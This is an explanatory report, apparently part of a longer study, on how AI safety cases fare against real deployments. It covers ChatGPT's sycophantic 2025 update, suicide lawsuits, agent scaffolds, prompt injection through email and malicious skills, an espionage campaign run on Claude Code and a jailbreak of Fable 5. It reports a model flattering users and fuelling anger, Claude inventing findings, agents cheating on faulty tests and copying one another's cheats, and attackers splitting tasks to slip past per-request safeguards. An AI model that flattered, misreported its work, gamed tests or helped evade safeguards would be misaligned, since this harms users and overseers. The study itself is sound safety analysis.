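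Real safeguards have similar limits. When Anthropic introduced its 2025 measures, it said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular requests, or to protect single, commonly available facts. In the accompanying report, the company assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and accepted that protection was weaker against threats that require less help.

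The report also described a possibility that the simulation leaves out, in which a novice uses the assistant briefly to draw up a detailed plan and then carries it out over several months without further help. Clymer and colleagues exclude this by assuming that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. If that is wrong, the novice in the example could ask all 40 questions in the first weekend after a jailbreak appears. Restricting access a month later would stop others from doing the same, but this novice would already have the answers. Anthropic thought sustained advice would help such a person much more than a single short exchange, but said it could not be confident about how likely the quicker route was.

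## ChatGPT used for personal advice and emotional support

Unlike the novices in the misuse example, most people who put a chatbot to a new use don't intend harm. Someone who first uses it for essays finds that it gives patient answers at any hour, and soon asks it about a marriage, a rash or a bad night. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a well-documented example of this. OpenAI has published two accounts of an update that made ChatGPT far too agreeable, figures on how people use it, and estimates of how many users show signs of distress. It has also argued in court that one such use was unforeseeable.

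### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Four days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained why the company was withdrawing this one. OpenAI had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive, but it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous", a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. A longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admitted that as well as flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

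According to the longer account, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them on several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

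Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could increase it. A man who has drafted a furious message to his brother may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells him he is right. His rating records how the answer felt at that moment, and nobody asks him again after he has sent the message.

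Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Experienced staff talked with the model to get a feel for it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
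- A small number of users tried the new version, so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and habits with those of other users.

OpenAI also tests its frontier models for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

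Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described this as the wrong call. The trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up rating that had helped cause the problem, and users who enjoy flattery would rate a more flattering model higher.

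The release began on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

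Five days is fast compared with the month that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and someone can act on bad advice within an hour. The speed also depended on the fault being obvious. If an update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, users might have kept pressing thumbs-up for months.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier, and the use had not been "a primary focus".

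### How common the use is

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and outside academics. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts, according to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and no researcher read the messages.

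Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Users asked for information or advice in about half of all messages. Only 1.9% of messages fell under "relationships and personal reflection", so emotional support appears to be a marginal use.

That impression is misleading for a safety analysis because people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is nearly 50 million. The categories may also hide some of the use, since a question about coping with insomnia after a divorce could count as health advice. The share of messages is also weak evidence of how much any one person depends on the chatbot.

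OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) comes closer to measuring the danger. It estimates how often worrying conversations occur, using detailed definitions that OpenAI wrote with clinicians' help. The last column below applies its percentages to the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had reported shortly before.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
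|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The message figure for suicide is slightly broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect on measurements of something so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce 700,000 false alarms a week, more than the total in the first row.

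The estimates show that about a million people a week may be showing signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT, whose release tests had concentrated on malicious users. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because a service used by about a tenth of the world's adults will have many users in crisis whatever it does.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to a summary of their complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he had begun using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. The parents allege that the chatbot went on to encourage and even instruct him in self-harm. They write that it had moved into "the role of confidant and therapist", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit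 From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also argue that OpenAI could have detected and stopped these conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material.

Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update came out, so no release test of that update could have helped him. The suit concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update, and the rollback only returned users to an earlier version of the same model. The weakness of safeguards in long conversations may matter more here. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that, shortly after the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. A test that puts one alarming question to a fresh chat is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT will respond to the several-hundredth message from someone who has confided in it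 for months.

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Adam's misuse, or his unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use, had contributed to any harm. It cited its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

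OpenAI has since made a related argument about a different kind of harm. In September 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent several other families, argues that the death of another user, Amaurie Lacey, was a foreseeable consequence of releasing inadequately tested products at scale.

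The California courts have not moved quickly. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined Raine with 11 other cases and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years.

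In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. The families' cases were still under way in San Francisco at the start of December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, and whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still unsettled.

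### Unforeseeable, or foreseeable and unanalysed

A court will have to decide questions of duty and causation. A safety engineer can leave those aside and judge the safety case by whether a careful hazard analysis would have included this use.

OpenAI's defence is most plausible for a single user, since nobody at the company could have known in September 2024 that a particular schoolboy who wanted help with his homework would later talk to ChatGPT about suicide. But a hazard analysis only requires recognising that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will be in danger, without predicting which ones, and that some of those will mention it to a chatbot that replies with apparent sympathy.

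OpenAI had plenty of warning before the GPT-4o update. The first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, Character.AI, was filed in October 2024, six months earlier. In March 2025 OpenAI published research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT. Its release tests already included questions about suicide, so the company evidently expected users to raise the subject. It had analysed single dangerous questions but had no release test for the long, trusting relationships in which users might ask them.

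Personal advice may even have been part of ChatGPT's purpose. In its first account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that it wanted ChatGPT to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", and many of the decisions people find hardest are personal. By October 2025 the company was describing ChatGPT as a supportive space for people to process their feelings, so a use that had received little attention that spring had become close to an intended one.

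The terms of use do little to change this. They may be enforceable as a contract, but they are a weak safeguard for a teenager in distress, who is unlikely to read them. The attorneys general note that OpenAI gave its app an age rating of 12+ or 13+, so OpenAI could expect teenagers among its users. A clause covering a use shows that the developer anticipated it, but not how the developer will prevent it.

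OpenAI has a better case that it could not have foreseen the cause of the April episode. Several changes that each looked harmless combined to make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI's engineers may have had no good way to predict that. But a test for sycophancy could have detected the result even if nobody understood the cause. The use of ChatGPT for personal advice and emotional support was foreseeable, and OpenAI had left most of it unanalysed.

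### Why a case about catastrophes would have stayed true

Suppose OpenAI had written a sound safety case for GPT-4o, arguing that the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people would stay below 10⁻⁷, the objective Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch. Neither the sycophantic update nor the harms alleged in Raine would have made that claim false.

The harm could become large without affecting that claim. Roughly one million users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If bad answers led to one additional death per 100,000 of them each week, an invented rate, there would be 10 additional deaths a week, or 520 a year. Each death would be a separate event, far below the objective's threshold of 1,000 deaths, so the probability of a catastrophe would not change.

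A top claim about total expected harm would be more sensitive. If the developer had promised that the model would add no more than 25 deaths a year, the limit in the earlier misuse example, 520 deaths would be about 20 times the limit. Such a claim would also require the developer to subtract the deaths that ChatGPT prevents, for example by persuading someone to call a crisis line. OpenAI's estimates don't show how many deaths ChatGPT causes or prevents, so the true balance could be worse than in this example or much better.

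A safety case can reasonably be limited to catastrophes, provided that readers don't take it for a general assurance. But the limit affects which problems get attention inside a company. OpenAI conceded that its review of general model behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the risks it already tracked. Testers who felt that the April update was slightly off had only their judgement to set against the figures, whereas a tester who found that GPT-4o could help with a biological weapon could have invoked an established process.

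A broader claim, that ChatGPT was safe enough for the people who ordinarily use it, would have held up poorly. It would have assumed that serious harm comes mainly from malicious users and that users' approval is a fair guide to their welfare. The update disproved the second assumption within a weekend. If the families' allegations are right, the first was already false, and OpenAI corrected its analysis only after the harm had occurred, too late for a safety case to survive by being revised.

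### What OpenAI added to its tests

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

Tests for the more serious conditions took longer. When OpenAI released its August 2025 version of GPT-5, it had no standard test for emotional reliance, or for conversations with people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It introduced both with an update on 3 October and then ran them on the August version as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results as the share of answers that did not break the company's rules:

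| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent (existing) | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The August version did far worse on the new tests than on the existing one, partly because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are not typical of real conversations. This choice of cases may also make the October scores overstate how good the new version is. A developer that trains a model on its collected failures should expect a large improvement on those cases and a smaller one on cases nobody has collected.

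Human judges found a smaller improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers to difficult conversations counted 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. OpenAI estimated that the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic had fallen by 65% to 80% since August. These comparisons use different baselines and can't be combined into one figure, but they all show an improvement.

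Other changes address long conversations. OpenAI decided to send chats that show signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, even if the user had chosen a different model. The reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also wrote difficult long conversations based on real situations, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them.

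In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. The signs may be subtle or scattered through otherwise ordinary messages. For now the company uses the summaries for suicide, self-harm and threats to other people. It may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where a request can also look harmless on its own.

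## Chat models turned into agents

The bad advice that ChatGPT gave in 2025 did harm only if somebody acted on it. A scaffold, which is software built around a model, can remove that step by turning the model into an agent that pursues a task over many steps with little human input. The model may be exactly the one its developer tested, but how much it can do before a person looks depends on the scaffold, which someone else may have written.

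### How a scaffold turns answers into actions

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks one to help her collect unpaid invoices. It writes a reminder, and she reads it, corrects the amount and sends it. A hazard analysis of this use can assume that a person reads every answer before it has any effect, that a person has to carry out any harm, and that requests arrive no faster than someone can type.

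A chat model becomes an agent when it is given tools. The scaffold supplies a list of commands that the model may write, such as one to open a file or send an email. When the model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model still only produces text, but that text can now cause harm without a person acting on it. For example, if the model mistakenly writes a threatening letter to a customer who has already paid, the software can send it without anyone reviewing the draft.

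Tools also expose the model to text written by strangers. To match payments to invoices, the model has to read the firm's incoming mail, and a customer could send an email with a hidden instruction to mark every debt as settled. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the owner's instructions, and may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A developer who assumed that all instructions come from the user would have missed this risk.

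A chatbot stops after each answer and waits. An agent's scaffold runs the model in a loop, returning the result of each command and prompting it for the next step until it produces an answer with no command in it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold of this kind in *Aligning AI Teams*, in which a new task or message also wakes an idle agent. One instruction from the owner may lead to hundreds of requests that she never reads. The novice in the earlier misuse example would have taken 20 days to collect 40 answers. An agent making two requests a second would take 20 seconds, although anyone working in a laboratory would still have to wait for the experiments.

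A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Scaffolds add memory by saving notes and feeding the relevant ones back later, so a task can run for days. A filter that checks one conversation at a time then covers only a fragment of the task, and a false note or planted instruction can affect work done a week later.

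How much damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. The owner may let it read one folder, or give it full access to her computer and bank account. She may require it to ask before each payment, though someone who has approved 200 harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully. When a customer builds the scaffold, the model's developer doesn't make these choices. A model that is almost harmless in one firm can therefore be able to empty a bank account in another, even though its test scores are the same.

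### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that ran on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

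The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to security-testing tools, most of them standard and open-source. Claude split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other copies of itself. The attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences, and each task looked routine on its own. A safeguard that judges one request at a time has little evidence of an attack in such a case.

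People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work. But the operator's few minutes included the decision to attack, so these percentages describe labour and are a poor measure of control.

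Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which gave the victims some protection that no one had designed. Mythos Preview's later results on a simulated network suggest that better models reduce this protection.

The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Ten days is well within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but the intruders had already taken data. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how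 long it went unnoticed.

They can't check much of the rest either. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. It estimated Claude's share from its own analysis of request volumes and activity patterns. The company had a commercial reason to stress how capable its model was, and it ended its account by urging defenders to use AI. But it also admitted that its product had helped spies get into government agencies, and it described failures that make the product look worse.

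The account is weakest on uplift. The attackers were a well-resourced, professional group using common tools, and they got into only a few of their 30 targets. A skilled team with ordinary scripts might have done as well, though more slowly. Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now mount such attacks was therefore a prediction that this campaign could not confirm.

Anthropic had foreseen this use. In the summer of 2025 it had reported on attackers who used Claude in a similar way but directed the operation themselves, and its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It was surprised by how quickly attackers used those capabilities at scale. A safety case limited to mass-casualty events would have held as written, but a claim that Anthropic's safeguards kept Claude from breaking into organisations would have failed. Anthropic repaired the safeguards after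 the harm had occurred.

### OpenClaw and the scaffold nobody assessed

Anthropic controlled Claude Code and could watch what people did with it, but OpenClaw came from outside the AI companies. It is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to a chat model, and it had been renamed twice by the end of January 2026. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), it let a model browse the web, read and write files, keep a calendar, shop, send emails and connect to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. More than 85,000 people bookmarked the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in about a week.

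Security failures followed almost at once. Many users set up the software so that anyone on the internet could find its control page. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that the search service Censys counted about 1,000 such installations and then more than 21,000 less than a week later. A rival service, Shodan, later found 17,903, according to SOCRadar, another security firm. Some required a proper login, but others revealed past conversations and settings, and the worst let visitors run commands. OpenClaw also stored passwords and access keys as plain text, so anyone who broke into the computer could read them.

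OpenClaw's code also had flaws. Tenable, which sells security software, describes one that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer with all the user's permissions. The maintainers released fixes on 30 January, but Securonix, another security company, cites an analysis in which 78% of the exposed installations were still running older versions.

Users could extend the assistant with "skills", add-on packages from the public registry ClawHub. Almost anyone could upload one, since the main requirement was a GitHub account at least a week old. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports at least 14 malicious skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January. By 1 February researchers had found more than 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Many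 posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and their instructions tricked people into downloading malware. Skills run on the user's machine, so a malicious one can directly access sensitive files.

Most of these accounts come from security companies, which have a commercial reason to sound alarmed. Much of what they describe is ordinary bad security, also found in other popular programs written in a hurry. The AI model made it worse mainly by giving people a reason to give one program access to their email, files and passwords and leave it running unattended.

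OpenClaw poses a different problem for a safety case than the misuse example of Clymer and colleagues. In that example, the user is the attacker, so the developer checks identities and bans suspicious accounts. With OpenClaw, the user was the victim of a stranger who had written a skill or found an open control page. Checking identities doesn't help here because the account belongs to an honest customer, and banning the account would protect that customer only by taking the assistant away.

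Model companies had few good ways to respond, since they couldn't patch software that wasn't theirs. A company can train its models to ignore instructions planted in web pages and emails, and it can refuse requests from a scaffold it considers unsafe. Refusing those requests also cuts off the scaffold's careful users, who can move to a competitor's model or an open-weight one the same day. An agent tidying its owner's inbox may also send the company requests very similar to those from an agent under a stranger's control.

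Stolen passwords don't disprove a claim about catastrophes, but a claim that the model was safe for people who gave it full access to their computers would have failed within days. A buffer for growth in capability would not have helped, because no one had made the model any more capable.

### Whether a buffer can absorb better scaffolds

Scaffolds can also make a model more capable. The imaginary developer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets aside two buffers for gains in capability, one for further training and one for a year of better prompts and scaffolds.

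An early survey shows why the first is hard to set. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. To get the same improvement from training alone, the developer would have needed more than five times as much computing for most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

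The sketch's imaginary model needed 10²⁶ operations to train and has a training allowance of just over a tenth of that. A technique that needs 1% of the original training compute would use 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the allowance, but could improve the model as much as training it with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have. A compute limit is therefore a poor guide to how much the model can improve. The developer can reduce the problem by using the whole allowance on the best techniques available and testing the result, but that covers only techniques that exist at the time. The survey's figures are also rough, because they come from benchmarks and different techniques help with different tasks, and two fivefold gains may not combine into a 25-fold gain.

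The buffer for a year of gains depends on a forecast of those gains. The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is expected to complete a given share of the time, usually half. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

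From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models had gone from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A developer who had allowed for a year of growth at the older rate would have seen that much growth in about six months.

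That comparison is too harsh on the developer in one respect, because METR's trend runs across successive models, and each new model should get its own safety case. A buffer has to cover how much an old model improves when people put it into new scaffolds, and the trend doesn't separate this from improvements in the models themselves. The developer could measure the effect of new scaffolds directly by retesting the released model every few months in the best ones then available.

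Forecasts of the overall trend have a mixed record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March she thought this forecast much too cautious, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, but the numbers aren't strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks.

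The measurements are becoming less certain too. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time barely changed, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At that factor, an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. A developer can't tell how much of a buffer remains if the uncertainty in the measurement is larger than the buffer.

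Others think the trend overstates what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares it with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to using the trend to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about attacks, because METR measures tasks with clear answers, and attacks can have similarly clear results, such as whether a stolen password works.

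A fixed buffer can therefore cover better scaffolds for some months, provided the developer states it as a level of capability, gives it an expiry date and keeps testing. It can't cover wider permissions, because they make the same capability more dangerous.

### Testing agents before release

Developers have a good reply to some of this. They now sell agents themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so agentic use is an intended use that they have to analyse. Outside evaluators also test agentic use. METR first tries several scaffolds, which can include Claude Code and Codex, on a small set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and checks for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring.

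A developer that supplies the scaffold can also narrow the operational context by setting default permissions, requiring approval for risky commands and recording what the agent does. This is closer to the self-driving car's defined domain than anything available for a plain chat model. A safety case for such a product can include testable claims about approvals and logs.

Such tests still cover only the setups that testers tried. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and most include nothing like a live inbox of messages from strangers. The spies added their own tools to Anthropic's agent. An evaluation like METR's also takes at least one to two weeks, while OpenClaw became a widely used scaffold in about a week.

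### From one agent to many

Customers can also run many copies of a well-tested agent together. Srinivasan and colleagues examined whether agents still behave well in such groups. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. The instructions set two goals, catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

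No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect program that treated only the 27 patients with sepsis would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times.

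With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the same team's score on another task.

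Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between the single agent and the team. The explanation fit the recommender less well. Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective change was giving one coder authority over the safety of the whole program and having the manager write down the safety requirements first.

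The study covers only Claude models, and its standard of good behaviour is whatever the single agent chose. That standard is ambiguous, because a team that saved money at the expense of patients had still met one of its two stated goals. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoids this ambiguity because its instructions plainly forbade the behaviour being studied. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. Agents could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

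When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A low cheating rate in single-agent tests therefore gives little assurance about teams. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. Once the system accepts that cheat, most of the others are likely to copy it.

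Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no "accepted" labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in these networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

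Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model and planted the first cheat in most of them. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. So the spread of cheating varies from model to model, and a developer can test for it before release. To rely on the result, the developer would have to specify in the safety case how many agents the test involved and what they could see of one another's work, because customers can change both without changing the model.

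## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn after a jailbreak, then released again

A developer that can't foresee how customers will set up their agents can still try to block the dangerous requests those agents make. Anthropic relied on this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, a US government order led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic released it again on 1 July. The company and the government apparently disagreed about how good the safeguards had to be.

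### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers, without some of the safeguards, as Mythos 5 to vetted organisations only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows why the public version needed those safeguards. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences missing. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

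Anthropic therefore couldn't argue that the underlying model was incapable of helping attackers, so it arranged for a weaker model, Opus 4.8, to answer dangerous requests. A probe monitors Fable 5's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps determine whether to block the exchange. After a block, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's products, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic did the same for most questions about biology and chemistry, and for suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers.

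In one hacking test, the classifiers intervened in 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 did. This safeguards argument contained an inability argument, since it held only if the classifiers caught the request and Opus 4.8 was safe enough to answer it.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Its goal was to make them so slow and costly that staff could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. In the system card, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

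### What the red teams found

Before launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

If testers work for N hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour, at 95% confidence and assuming that every hour is equally likely to succeed. After 3,000 hours, for example, it could still be one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. Once a model is public, 125 people could put in 1,000 hours in one eight-hour day.

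The hours of testing were also far from equal. Anthropic estimates that a public contest involved about 1,000 hours of work and 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after a block. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, all unsuccessful.

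Specialists with more time got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with the new safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability after spending five days adapting an attack it had developed against an earlier version. AISI tested the final safeguards and within a few hours got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5, working as an agent, to carry out several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably get a complete one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

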